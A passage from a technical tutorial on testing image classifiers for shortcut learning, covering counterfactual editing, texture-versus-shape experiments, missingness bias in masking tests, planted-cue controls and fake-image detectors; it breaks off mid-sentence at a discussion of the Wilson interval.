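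FastDiME relies on a diffusion model, a network that has learned to estimate the noise in a noisy picture. Such a model can generate a picture from pure noise by removing a little of the noise at a time. To edit an existing picture, FastDiME starts partway through this process:

1. It adds enough noise to the original to obscure the details but not the overall layout.
2. It estimates what the picture would look like without the noise, and a separate classifier, trained to recognise pacemakers, rates this estimate.
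3. It removes a little noise while shifting the picture in the direction that makes "pacemaker" less likely. A penalty keeps the picture close to the original.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until no noise is left. Halfway through, it starts to restore the original picture wherever the edit has made little difference.

The second step accounts for most of the gain in speed. An older method, DiME, ran the whole remaining denoising process at every step to obtain a clean picture for the classifier. FastDiME calculates an estimate directly:

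clean value = (noisy value − √(1 − *a*) × estimated noise) / √*a*.

Here *a* is close to 1 when there is little noise and close to 0 when there is almost only noise. For a pixel with a noisy value of 0.7, an estimated noise of 0.5 and *a* = 0.64, the clean value is (0.7 − 0.6 × 0.5) / 0.8 = 0.5. Editing 1,000 photographs of faces took 46 minutes instead of 12 hours.

A separate classifier guides the editing. The engineer then runs the classifier under test on the original and edited pictures and compares its probabilities. Weng and colleagues checked the method on classifiers whose reliance on the shortcut they could control. For each task, they built three training sets, in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive examples contained the shortcut. At 50%, the shortcut carried no information about the label. The table shows how the average probability of the positive class changed, in percentage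 points.

| Class and shortcut | Positives with the shortcut in training | Fall when FastDiME removes it | Rise when FastDiME adds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 100% | 40 | 26 |
| | 75% | 14 | 3 |
| | 50% | −1 | 2 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 100% | 4 | 22 |
| | 75% | 1 | 10 |
| | 50% | −1 | 2 |
| Malignant skin lesion, ruler | 100% | 15 | 20 |
| | 75% | 1 | 9 |
| | 50% | −4 | 3 |
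| Age, smile | 100% | 36 | 27 |
| | 75% | 18 | 4 |
| | 50% | 9 | −4 |

The effects were largest for the classifiers trained with a perfect correlation and mostly close to zero for those trained with none. Testing only the removal of chest drains would have shown almost no effect, even at 100% correlation, while adding them raised the predicted probability of a collapsed lung by 22 points. For pacemakers, removal had the larger effect. These differences could come from the classifiers or from the editing, since the diffusion model may be better at adding a drain than at removing one.

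Weng and colleagues also report the average size of the change, ignoring its direction. This was 12 points for the pacemaker classifier trained without any correlation, although the average changes in the table almost cancel out. Individual predictions evidently moved in both directions for reasons that had little to do with a learned shortcut. An engineer who measures only the size of the change therefore needs to compare it with the change in a classifier without the shortcut.

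The main risk is that the editing tools learn the same correlation as the suspect classifier. If most pacemakers in their training data appear next to enlarged hearts, removing the pacemaker may also shrink the heart, and a change in the suspect classifier's answer would then be correct. To reduce this risk, Weng and colleagues trained the guiding classifier for the medical pictures only on patients with the disease. They still found some edits that changed more than the intended feature, so a subject expert should check a sample of the edited pictures.

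### Texture or shape

The best-known conflict test concerns ordinary image classifiers. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the surface of a chair, using software that redraws one picture in the style of another. People mostly classified the images by shape, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly classified them by texture. Many researchers concluded that such networks have a built-in texture bias.

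Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the design:

- The "texture" also contained colours and pieces of outline from the second object, so a network could respond to it without using texture.
- The texture covered the whole picture, including the background, while the shape appeared only once. Convolutional networks add up evidence from all over the picture, so this arrangement favoured the texture.
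- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the silhouettes of the objects, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

Burgert and colleagues suppressed one cue at a time instead of putting cues in conflict. They used 50 pictures from each of 16 categories. To suppress overall shape, they cut each picture into 9 tiles and shuffled them, which destroys the outline of a dog but leaves its eyes and paws intact. To break up these parts too, which they call local shape, they shuffled 36 smaller tiles. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. Twenty people also saw the same kinds of pictures, each shown for a fifth of a second.

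The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept. ResNet50 is a convolutional network, ViT is a transformer, and CLIP is a transformer trained to match pictures with their captions.

| | Overall shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
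| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The 28% is hard to reconcile with a network that recognises objects mainly by texture. Each small tile still shows fur, metal or feathers, but that was often not enough for ResNet50 to identify the object. Part of the drop comes from the scoring rule, which counted an answer as correct only if its probability exceeded 50%. Accepting the most probable label regardless of its probability raises the figure to 36%, still far below the 84% for suppressed texture.

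The treatments were not equally strong, which weakens the comparison. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, whereas shuffling 36 tiles left less than a fifth of the shape. A stronger filter might have lowered accuracy further, but it would also have damaged the edges. Shuffling also adds sharp borders between tiles, which could themselves confuse a network. Some modern training methods use similarly disrupted pictures, so the newer networks may have scored better partly because they were trained on such pictures.

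Another experiment avoids part of this problem by suppressing two cues at once. Networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour. This supports the conclusion that shape matters more on ordinary photographs, although the experiment relies on the same imperfect filters.

Some classes also differ from the average. On the full ImageNet, 88% of classes depended more on local shape than on texture, but zebras were among those that depended unusually little on local shape, which fits the earlier finding about zebra-striped clothes. The training data also matter. ResNet50 networks trained on aerial and satellite pictures, where fields and housing look like textures, lost much more accuracy when the filter removed texture. An engineer therefore has to test a convolutional network on the task in question to know whether it relies more on texture or shape.

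### Why the two kinds of test can disagree

The 2019 result and the later one can both be correct, because a conflict test and a suppression test measure different things. Two invented networks illustrate this. Each chooses between classes A and B by adding up evidence, and a positive total favours A. In both, a shape adds 3 points for its class. In the first, texture always adds 4 points. In the second, texture adds 4 points when it fills the whole picture, but only 1 in ordinary photographs, where it covers just the object. The table shows the probability of A for a picture with the shape of A.

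| | Original, with texture of A | Texture removed | Shape removed | Conflict, with texture of B everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 99.9% | 95.3% | 98.2% | 26.9% |
| Second network | 98.2% | 95.3% | 73.1% | 26.9% |

Both networks follow the texture in the conflict test, so it can't distinguish them. The suppression tests show that the first network can classify with either cue, while the second depends more on shape. For the second network, the conflict test measures how strong the texture is in the artificial picture, not how much the network uses texture in ordinary photographs. Burgert and colleagues suspect this kind of error in the 2019 experiment.

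A suppression test can also mislead. The first network classifies pictures correctly without texture, which might suggest that texture is harmless, but the wrong texture reverses its answer. An engineer should suppress a cue that is expected to be missing when the classifier is in use, and use a conflict test if the cue is expected to appear with the wrong class. The conflict test matters more for a cue that an attacker could add on purpose, such as a watermark or a stock phrase.

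### Varying how reliably texture predicts the label

In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied how reliable a shortcut cue was in training. They laid one of ten artificial textures over each CIFAR-10 picture and controlled what they call cue precision, the probability *p* that the texture matched the picture's class. With ten classes, a texture that matches 10% of the time carries no information about the label.

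In general, the information that the texture carries about the label, measured in bits, is

log₂ K + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/(K − 1)).

For ten classes, this gives 0 bits at *p* = 0.10, 0.74 at 0.50, 1.72 at 0.75 and 3.32 at 1. Raising *p* from 0.75 to 1 therefore adds almost as much information as raising it from 0.10 to 0.75.

In the first experiment, Park and colleagues kept the weights of existing networks fixed and trained only a simple classifier on their features. The table gives averages over seven sets of features, one of which was the raw pixels. "Same pairing" means test pictures in which texture and class appeared together as often as in training.

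| Texture matches the class in training | Accuracy, same pairing | Conflict: object named | Conflict: texture named | Accuracy, texture removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57.9% | 56.9% | 4.9% | 65.9% |
| 25% | 72.0% | 55.2% | 9.9% | 66.1% |
| 50% | 84.0% | 50.8% | 18.3% | 65.7% |
| 75% | 91.3% | 44.9% | 29.3% | 62.7% |
| 100% | 100% | 11.4% | 85.5% | 35.6% |

As the texture became more reliable, accuracy on the usual test rose from 58% to 100%, but the classifiers became worse at naming the object when it conflicted with the texture. Between 10% and 75% reliability, the share of textures named in the conflict test rose sixfold, while accuracy without the texture fell by only three points. These classifiers had learned the objects about as well as before and had also learned the texture. At 100% reliability, they still recognised 36% of objects without the texture, but only 11% with a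 wrong texture.

Lower picture quality increased reliance on the shortcut. When Park and colleagues degraded the training pictures but kept the texture perfectly reliable, accuracy without the texture was 12.9%, close to guessing. Blurring or otherwise damaging the data is therefore not a safe way to discourage a shortcut, because it may hide the object more than the cue. The texture's strength mattered less than its reliability. Even the faintest texture determined the prediction in 60% of conflicts when it had always matched the class in training.

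Networks trained end to end were more susceptible than classifiers on fixed features. When the texture had matched the class 75% of the time, the networks classified by texture in 75% of conflicts, compared with 29% for the classifiers on fixed features. Networks trained with an uninformative texture did so in 7%. Park and colleagues then trained those networks further on data in which the texture strongly predicted the label. The networks classified by texture in 83% of conflicts after one pass and in all of them after 48. This change could not have been predicted from a conflict test done before the further training.

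## Checking the test for false alarms and missed shortcuts

When an engineer covers the colour chart in an oak picture with a grey rectangle, this adds a rectangle that was not in the training pictures. If the prediction changes, either the missing chart or the added rectangle could be the cause. This is the main objection to perturbation tests. It also applies to isolation and insertion tests, because they too produce pictures unlike the training data.

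Unfamiliarity can greatly reduce accuracy. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour. A network trained on ordinary photographs had an accuracy of 76.68% on ordinary photographs but only 0.5% on the altered ones. A new network trained on altered photographs classified 63.53% of them correctly. The remaining pixels were therefore enough for fairly accurate classification, and most of the first network's drop in accuracy came from the pictures' unfamiliar appearance.

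### Masks that change predictions by themselves

Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, found a clear example in a photograph of a garden spider on its web. The classifier was ResNet-50, a convolutional network that computes features for each cell of a 7-by-7 grid, averages them, and passes the average to its last layer. That layer is a weighted sum, so the score for the whole picture equals the average of the scores each cell would get on its own. Karjauv used this to label each cell separately, and compared four versions of the picture. In two of them, a generative model had replaced the spider with plausible background, a technique called inpainting.

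| Version of the picture | Labels of the cells that show web |
|---|---|
| Original | "Spider web" |
| Spider covered by a mask | Some change to "garden spider" |
| Spider removed by inpainting | "Spider web" |
| Spider removed by inpainting, same mask added | Some change to "garden spider" |

The mask caused the change, since the inpainted picture also has a web and no spider, but its cells keep the label "spider web". Masks of other colours had the same effect. Someone who saw only the first two versions might conclude instead that the network uses the web as a substitute for the missing spider. It is still unknown why a mask favours the class it hides.

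This was a single picture, and the classifier labelled the whole picture "garden spider" with and without the mask, so an ordinary removal test would have recorded no change. Across garden spider pictures, masking the object raised the share with at least one background cell labelled "garden spider" from 33.3% to 66.7%, one of the largest increases. Over all classes, the corresponding share fell from 34.5% to 28.7%.

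In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "missingness bias" for systematic changes in predictions caused by how an experimenter represents missing content. When they blacked out small squares in ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few classes such as "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", which a grid of black squares somewhat resembles. Predictions changed quickly even when the experimenters removed the least relevant squares first. Once they had masked a quarter of the picture, most of the new labels were unrelated to its content.

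Missingness bias can also look just like a one-sided rule. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a transformer that correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan but predicted "healthy" when the researchers masked irrelevant areas and left the tumour visible. Over many scans, the predictions drifted towards "healthy" even when the masks avoided the central area, where tumours were most likely. An engineer who had masked a suspected cue in these scans could easily have mistaken "healthy" for the default class. Base-rate reversion is another possible explanation for such a drift.

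Both groups measure the bias by comparing how often the classifier predicts each class with and without masks:

bias = Σ m_k ln(m_k / c_k),

where m_k is the share of masked pictures labelled k and c_k is the share of unmasked pictures labelled k. If a classifier divides clean scans evenly between two classes but labels 90% of masked scans "healthy", the bias is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. A value of 0 means no shift. A true one-sided rule also produces a high value when the masks cover its cue, so the measure can only identify a reaction to masks if the suspected cue stays visible.

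### The same change elsewhere

The simplest control is to cover another part of the same picture, away from the cue, and compare the effects. The covered area should match the original mask in size and shape. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed parts of photographs of 200 kinds of bird, either as scattered pixels or as one randomly placed rectangle, and trained a new network for each condition.

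| Share of the picture removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Unfamiliarity cannot explain the difference, because each network had trained on pictures with the same kind of damage. A rectangle can hide a whole bird, while scattered pixels leave most of its outline and colours recognisable. An engineer who covers a chart with a rectangle and uses scattered pixels as the control will therefore overestimate the chart's importance.

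It is better to move the rectangle to perhaps 20 random places in each picture and look at the whole range of effects. If covering the chart lowers accuracy on oak by 95.5 points and none of the 20 other positions lowers it by more than 4, general damage is a poor explanation. The rectangle could still interact with whatever surrounds the chart, as the mask did with the spider's web. Karjauv's fourth picture controls for this. The engineer first removes the chart by inpainting, then puts the rectangle where the chart was, so any further change must come from the rectangle.

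### Several fills

The next control is to repeat the test with different fills. Using several plain colours is not enough, because they all leave a uniform area with a sharp edge. Jain and colleagues filled the area with the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each picture and a random colour for each pixel, and found much the same bias as with black. Blurring the area reduced the bias but did not fully remove the content. Even when they blurred entire pictures, they could still roughly recognise what many showed.

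In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) used LIME, an attribution method that masks random parts of the input, to compare eight plain fills with inpainting on a picture that the classifier labelled "band-aid". LIME ranked the plaster as the most important region with inpainting, but not with any of the plain fills. This is only one picture, and the evidence that the plaster mattered came from a gradient map. Still, it illustrates how a fill can make the test miss a real cue, since a plain patch with the outline of a plaster still looks rather like a plaster.

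Inpainting can fail in the opposite way, by restoring the cue. In another picture, the mask left thin edges of three rose hips uncovered, and the inpainting network, LaMa, painted the rose hips back in. When Lindl and colleagues widened the mask by 8 pixels on every side, LaMa painted background instead, and the classifier's confidence dropped sharply. An engineer who used only the narrower mask would have concluded that the classifier did not rely on the rose hips.

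They also measured realism by comparing the features of the altered pictures with those of real ones, where a lower score means greater similarity. LaMa scored 6.7, filling each region with its average colour scored 30.5, and DeepFill, an older inpainting network, scored 56.5. Inpainting is therefore not always more realistic than a plain colour. A good score also does not prove that the cue is gone, because a picture with perfectly restored rose hips would also score well. Someone has to look at a sample of the edited pictures to check that the cue has been removed.

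With a transformer, an engineer can also remove a region without putting anything in its place, because the model cuts a picture into square patches and processes each as a separate unit, called a token, which can be dropped. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends dropping tokens to avoid missingness bias. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, a transformer mostly kept its predictions when they dropped tokens. It was also less sensitive than ResNet-50 to blacked-out squares.

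Dropping content in this way does not always solve the problem. On one of the medical image datasets that Sridhar and colleagues used, the bias was 0.170 with black squares and 0.150 when the transformer ignored the masked areas. Filling those areas with the average colour reduced the bias to 0.097. Engineers should therefore measure the bias on their own classifier, whatever its architecture.

### A graded dose

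The engineer can also cover the chart bit by bit. Missingness bias usually grows with the masked area, so a reaction to the mask itself should grow at about the same rate wherever the mask is. If the classifier uses the chart, only covering the chart should have a large effect, as in the invented figures below.

| Share of the rectangle filled in | Oak labelled "oak", rectangle on the chart | Oak labelled "oak", rectangle elsewhere |
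|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 97% |
| 25% | 96% | 97% |
| 50% | 90% | 96% |
| 75% | 31% | 96% |
| 100% | 1.5% | 95% |

The drop may not be gradual. A network that can recognise the chart from one visible corner will keep predicting "oak" until that corner is gone. An engineer who tested only the 50% dose would see a 7-point effect and might dismiss it.

### A classifier known to be clean

All these comparisons use only the suspect classifier. A further control is to run the same test on a second classifier with the same architecture, trained on data in which the shortcut does not predict the class. For the oak and ash pictures, the engineer could paste charts into some and remove them from others, so that half of each class has one, and train a new network on the result. A network trained without any charts would be a worse comparison, because the unedited oak pictures would be unlike its training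 data.

The engineer then calculates

net effect = (chart effect − control effect) for the suspect − (chart effect − control effect) for the clean classifier.

If the effects are 95.5 and 2 points for the suspect and 3 and 2 points for the clean classifier, the net effect is (95.5 − 2) − (3 − 2) = 92.5 points. Clean classifiers often react a little to edits. For example, Weng and colleagues' pacemaker classifier did, even though it was trained without any correlation. The clean classifier is also clean only with respect to the chart and may have learned to rely on the white paper.

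### Retraining on altered pictures

Hooker and colleagues proposed a more thorough solution called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The experimenter removes the suspected content from both the training and test pictures, then trains new networks from random starting weights. Hooker and colleagues used ROAR to evaluate attribution methods, but it also works for testing a suspected cue.

An experiment on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, showed the benefit of retraining. The 12 uninformative features were removed first. The original model's accuracy fell quickly, even though the data had lost no useful information. Retrained models kept their accuracy until only the informative features were left.

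But retraining measures whether a network can learn the task without the chart, while a removal test on the original classifier measures whether that classifier needs it. If a new network gets 98% right on pictures without charts, the data must contain enough other evidence, but the original classifier may still have ignored all of it. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one under examination.

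The masks can also become a shortcut in the new training data. Only oak pictures have charts, so if the engineer covers every chart with a grey rectangle, the new network can learn that a grey rectangle means oak. Rong and colleagues found that the shape of the removed area strongly affected evaluations of this kind. The engineer can fix this by putting the same rectangles on the ash pictures, in the same positions and equally often.

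Jain and colleagues blacked out a random half of the squares in each training picture, regardless of its class. After training on these pictures, ResNet-50 kept its predictions much better when they masked test pictures. But random masks will sometimes hide most of the chart, and training on those pictures favors other cues for oak. The retrained network may therefore rely on the chart less than the original did, so finding no shortcut in it does not rule one out in the original.

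The newest approach leaves the network unchanged. Sridhar and colleagues replace its scores *z* for a masked picture with *Wz* + *b*, choosing *W* and *b* so that the corrected prediction matches the one for the unmasked picture. On the dataset where the bias was 0.170, this reduced it to 0.009, and across their medical datasets the correction often did at least as well as retraining. They conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial distortion of the output, but leave open whether this holds for every type of model.

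The correction makes attribution maps more reliable, but it is risky in a search for a default class. If hiding the chart turns oak into "ash", a correction trained on such pictures will shift the scores back towards "oak" and may conceal the pattern the engineer is looking for. It is safer to report the uncorrected counts next to those from the controls.

### Why a test can miss a shortcut

A test that passes all these controls can still miss a shortcut, most obviously one based on a cue nobody suspected. One way to look for unknown cues is to train a network that should be too simple for the task. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2023), in *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance*, argue that if such a network does almost as well as a large one, the data probably contain a shortcut. They tested the idea on handwritten digits with a colour for each class, and on small photographs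 they had redrawn with a different texture for each of 200 classes. Each network in the table was trained and tested on the same kind of picture.

| Pictures | Simple network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits | 90.8% | 99.6% |
| Coloured digits | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Ordinary photographs | 8.5% | 41.4% |
| Photographs with class textures | 70.1% | 88.0% |

The large network trained on coloured digits got only 38.4% of ordinary digits right, so it had learned a shortcut. The warning is clear for the photographs, because a single layer of filters should not be able to sort 200 kinds of object with 70% accuracy. It is much weaker for the digits, because the simple network did well even without colour. In practice, an engineer usually has only the suspect data and has to judge from experience how well a simple network ought to do. A low score from the simple network does not rule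 out shortcuts, because some may be too complex for it to learn.

The simple network can also help locate the cue. In another experiment, Dagaev and colleagues added a shortcut to 30% of the training pictures and tried to identify those pictures from a network's confidence in the correct label. This method classified 91.5% of pictures correctly with the simple network and 70.0% with a large one, which is no better than always guessing "no shortcut". An engineer can therefore sort the training pictures by the simple network's confidence and look for what the top few hundred have in common.

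Redundant cues also cause misses. Hooker and colleagues point out that retraining does not help, because the new network can use whichever cue is left. They recommend removing more and more content and watching for a sudden drop in accuracy. When there are only a few suspected cues, removing them in combination is quicker.

Masks also don't help with diffuse cues, such as traces of resizing. If the cue comes from processing, the engineer can process all the pictures the same way. For example, shrinking every oak and ash picture below the smallest original size and then enlarging it should remove most of the difference. This also removes fine detail from the leaves, so the engineer has to run the same test on the clean classifier. Processing the ash pictures the way the museum processed its scans would provide a conflict test.

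### Planted shortcuts as positive controls

A negative result means little unless the test could have found a shortcut of that kind. To check this, the engineer can use a planted shortcut as a positive control:

1. Add an artificial cue to a copy of the training data and train a new network on it.
2. Add the cue to test pictures of another class, to confirm that the network learned it.
3. Run the planned perturbation test on this network, without changing any settings.
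4. Repeat this with several networks, some with the planted cue and some without, and count the detections and false alarms. The person who reads the results should not know which networks are which.

Checking the test on only a few networks gives rough estimates of its error rates. If it raises no false alarm on 20 clean networks, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 14%, since a test with that rate would pass all 20 about one time in twenty (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

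Dagaev and colleagues planted two different cues that are still useful models for such a control. The local shortcut was a three-pixel line in the upper left corner, red for one class and blue for the other, which imitated a marker on an X-ray. The global shortcut was a faint noise pattern over the whole picture, different for each class, much like a slight distortion from a camera lens. They used all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and put the cue on 30% of the training pictures. A masking test that detects the line can easily miss the noise, so an engineer who tries both learns which kind of cue the test cannot find.

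In testing, each network classified pictures with the correct class's cue, the other class's cue, or no cue. Accuracy was very high with the correct cue and low with the wrong one, even though 70% of the training pictures had no cue.

These cues imitate a two-sided shortcut because each class has its own cue. To check whether a search can find one-sided rules, the engineer should plant a cue in only one class, as Bacha and George did with their red square.

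### The 4×4 patch

Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, used a planted cue to compare three architectures. They put a 4-by-4-pixel white patch in each training picture, in a different position for each class. The pictures came from MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), SVHN (house numbers), and CIFAR-10. They measured the difference in accuracy between test pictures with the patch and the same pictures without it.

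All three architectures were nearly perfect with the patch and much worse without it. The difference was largest for vision transformers, smaller for multilayer perceptrons (fully connected networks), and smallest for convolutional networks. Longer training and higher learning rates, meaning larger training steps, both increased reliance on the patch.

A later version, *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)* (Suhail, Goel and Sethi, 2026), also used patches whose brightness depended on the class. Transformers without positional encodings, the numbers that mark where each piece of the picture belongs, made almost no use of the real content. Convolutional networks were more resistant to the shortcut when the learning rate was low.

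The experiment is a good positive control for a removal test, since the test found a large effect in every architecture. It is weaker evidence about which architecture is safest. Accuracy with the patch is near 100%, so the measure depends almost entirely on accuracy without it. A network that is worse at recognising the objects will therefore show a larger difference, and transformers may be worse at this because they often need more data than these collections provide. Training each type of network without patches would have shown how much of the difference this explains.

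The choice of cue probably mattered too. Convolutional networks apply the same filters everywhere, which makes absolute position harder for them to use, and in the stars and moons example only the fully connected network had learned location. A texture cue might produce a different ranking. The transformers' high reliance on the patch is consistent with their low sensitivity to masks in the experiments of Jain and colleagues, because a network can classify well when content is missing and still rely on the easiest cue.

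### From planted patches to natural cues

A white patch is unusually easy for a perturbation test to detect because the experimenter knows exactly where it is, it always looks the same, and removing it changes nothing else. A natural cue may vary from picture to picture, overlap with the object or have several substitutes. Finding the patch therefore shows that the procedure works for small, separate marks, but gives little reason to trust a negative result for lighting, body posture or the sharpness of a scan. Suhail and Sethi leave natural shortcuts to future work.

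Planting a cue also changes what the network learns. If the patch is easier to detect than the chart, gradient starvation may prevent the new network from learning the chart at all. The engineer can therefore use this network to check whether the test can detect a patch, but not to find out whether the original network relied on the chart.

A planted cue is more informative if it resembles the suspected one, for example a printed card of a different design instead of a white square. A natural cue whose frequency the engineer can control is better still, such as the pacemakers, chest drains and rulers in the work of Weng and colleagues. If the measured effect grows with the correlation between cue and label and is near zero when there is no correlation, the test works for that cue. This check requires real pictures of each class both with and without the cue. The oak and ash dataset has no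 ash pictures with a chart and only about 60 oak pictures without one, so the engineer would have to photograph more leaves or settle for edited pictures.

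## Reading the results class by class: fake-image detectors

Detectors of AI-generated images are a well-documented example of classifiers with a default class, and researchers found this without editing any pictures. Pictures from a new image generator are still fake but may lack the traces that a detector learned from an older generator, so testing the detector on them works like a removal test on the class "fake".

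### An accuracy that looks like guessing

Ojha and colleagues studied a ResNet-50 detector trained on 360,000 real photographs and 360,000 pictures from ProGAN. ProGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to make pictures that a second network cannot tell from real ones. They tested the detector on fakes from five other generators, each time with an equal number of real pictures. The last column of the table can be calculated from the two per-class accuracies.

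| Source of the fakes | Real labelled "real" | Fakes labelled "fake" | Accuracy | All pictures labelled "real" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 98.64% | 62.91% | 80.77% | 67.9% |
| GauGAN | 99.40% | 59.10% | 79.25% | 70.2% |
| Latent diffusion | 99.61% | 3.05% | 51.33% | 98.3% |
| Guided diffusion | 99.14% | 4.67% | 51.90% | 97.2% |
| DALL-E mini | 99.61% | 4.90% | 52.26% | 97.4% |

On a balanced test of real and latent-diffusion pictures, the detector labelled 99.61% of the real pictures and 96.95% of the fakes "real", or 98.3% of all the pictures. Its overall accuracy was 51.33%, which looks like guessing when the two classes aren't reported separately.

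The same sum is useful even when the accuracy looks respectable. For CycleGAN, out of every 100 real and 100 fake pictures, the detector labelled 98.64 of the real ones and 37.09 of the fakes "real", or 67.9% of the total. It raised a false alarm on only 1.4% of the real pictures, so nearly all its errors were missed fakes.

### Why diffusion pictures passed as real

To find the cause, Ojha and colleagues used t-SNE, which places similar points close together on a plane, to plot the features that feed the detector's last layer. They plotted four groups of pictures: ProGAN fakes, the real pictures used to train ProGAN, diffusion fakes, and the real pictures used to train the diffusion model. The ProGAN fakes formed a compact cluster, and the other three groups were mixed together in a looser one. Ojha and colleagues called "real" a sink class because the detector assigned it everything that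 did not look like a GAN's fake.

They then compared the generators' frequencies. They subtracted a blurred copy from each picture to leave the fine detail, averaged the result over 2,000 pictures, and applied a Fourier transform. StarGAN and CycleGAN showed a distinct repeating pattern, which both diffusion models and real pictures lacked.

Their explanation is that the detector learned to check for this kind of pattern. This was enough to reduce the training error, so it largely ignored the features of real pictures. This is the process described earlier, in which training slows down once one class is recognisable.

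The plot and the spectra are indirect evidence. t-SNE can distort the size and spacing of clusters, and the spectra show that a pattern was available, not that the detector used it. A second detector makes the explanation more convincing. Ojha and colleagues trained it on the frequency spectra of CycleGAN pictures, which contain a grid of 3 by 3 blocks. It detected 100% of fakes from CycleGAN and from StarGAN, which has a similar grid, but only 0.2% of ProGAN's and 1.3% of latent diffusion's. On average it labelled 99.6% of real pictures correctly. An insertion test would be more direct. If the explanation is right, adding the grid to diffusion pictures should make the detector label them "fake".

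The result did not depend on the ResNet. When Ojha and colleagues trained a CLIP transformer on the same task, it detected only 3.91% of the latent-diffusion fakes. Adding latent-diffusion pictures to the training data improved detection of that generator's fakes, but not of fakes from other generators absent from the training data.

The detector could have learned from other differences between real and fake pictures. In *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images*, Rafi, Rosa and colleagues (2026) blurred, shrank or otherwise simplified both kinds of picture and trained new classifiers on each version. The classifiers still separated real from fake in almost every case. They failed only when very little of the picture was left, such as when a face was shrunk from 256 by 256 pixels to 4 by 4. Fakes therefore differ from real pictures in more than fine texture.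 But the training and test images came from the same generators, so the experiment does not show that these differences also appear in images from other generators.

### Four explanations for the same drop

A drop in accuracy on one class can have several causes. The table assumes that two classes, A and B, are equally common and that an engineer erases the suspected cue of each class in turn. General fragility here means that almost any change to the picture causes errors.

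| Explanation | Confusion matrix after erasing each class's cue | Confidence | Effect of an equal change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided rule that looks for A | Nearly all of A labelled B, and B still correct | As high for the errors as for ordinary examples of B | Almost none |
| A cue for every class | Errors in both classes, or one label for everything if a small constant breaks the tie | Falls in both classes, often to about 50% | Almost none |
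| Base-rate reversion | Similar mix of labels for both classes | Near the label frequencies in training, here 50% | Similar drift, if the pictures look equally unfamiliar |
| General fragility | Errors in both classes, without a consistent default | Varies, and can stay high | Similar errors |

As with the two bird networks, the engineer cannot always tell the first three rows apart from the confusion matrix alone, but usually can from the confidence. Missingness bias can look like the first row in both the confusion matrix and confidence columns, so the engineer needs the last column too.

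The ProGAN detector's results on real pictures rule out general fragility. Those pictures also came from collections new to the detector, yet it labelled over 99% of them correctly in the diffusion tests. Base-rate reversion is harder to rule out. The training data were balanced, so reversion should have left the scores close to a tie, but Ojha and colleagues report labels and rankings but no average confidence.

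Their test also cannot show whether the detector had learned a cue for "real", because they did not remove anything from the real pictures or add anything typical of real pictures to the fakes.

### Counting where the errors go

With two classes, an engineer can read the default class off the confusion matrix. With a thousand, it helps to have one number per class. Medi, Grabinski and Keuper (2024), in *Towards Class-wise Robustness Analysis*, use the class false positive score, which is the share of all errors that end up in a given class:

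CFPS(k) = examples of other classes labelled k / all misclassified examples.

If errors spread evenly over K classes, each class has a score of about 1/K. For the ProGAN detector on CycleGAN pictures, the score of "real" is 37.09 / (37.09 + 1.36) = 96.5%. On latent diffusion it is 96.95 / (96.95 + 0.39) = 99.6%. The two scores are almost the same, although the detector missed 37% of the fakes in the first test and 97% in the second. The score measures the direction of the errors but not their number, and even a score of 100% means very little if a classifier makes only three errors, so a report should also give the counts.

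Medi and colleagues calculated the score for CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist adversarial inputs. The networks had the lowest accuracy on birds, deer and dogs, but relatively few of their errors were predictions of those classes. They wrongly predicted "cat" much more often, and "cat" still had the highest score when the pictures were noisy or blurred. An attack that tried to force a chosen label succeeded more often when that label was "cat" than when it was "deer". Medi and colleagues suspect that cats vary so much in appearance that the network's region for "cat" borders on most of the others. A class can therefore be wrongly predicted often without being a default, so the engineer still has to erase cues and check the network's confidence.

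Papers also define accuracy for a class differently. For class k, the class-wise accuracy used by Medi and colleagues counts an example of another class as correct whenever the network does not label it k. With ten classes of equal size, a network that never predicts "deer" would score 90% on deer by this measure, but 0% by the per-class accuracy defined earlier.

### How certain is a per-class rate?

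A per-class rate comes from a limited number of pictures, and often from far fewer than the whole test set. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true rates. For an observed rate p on n pictures, the 95% interval is

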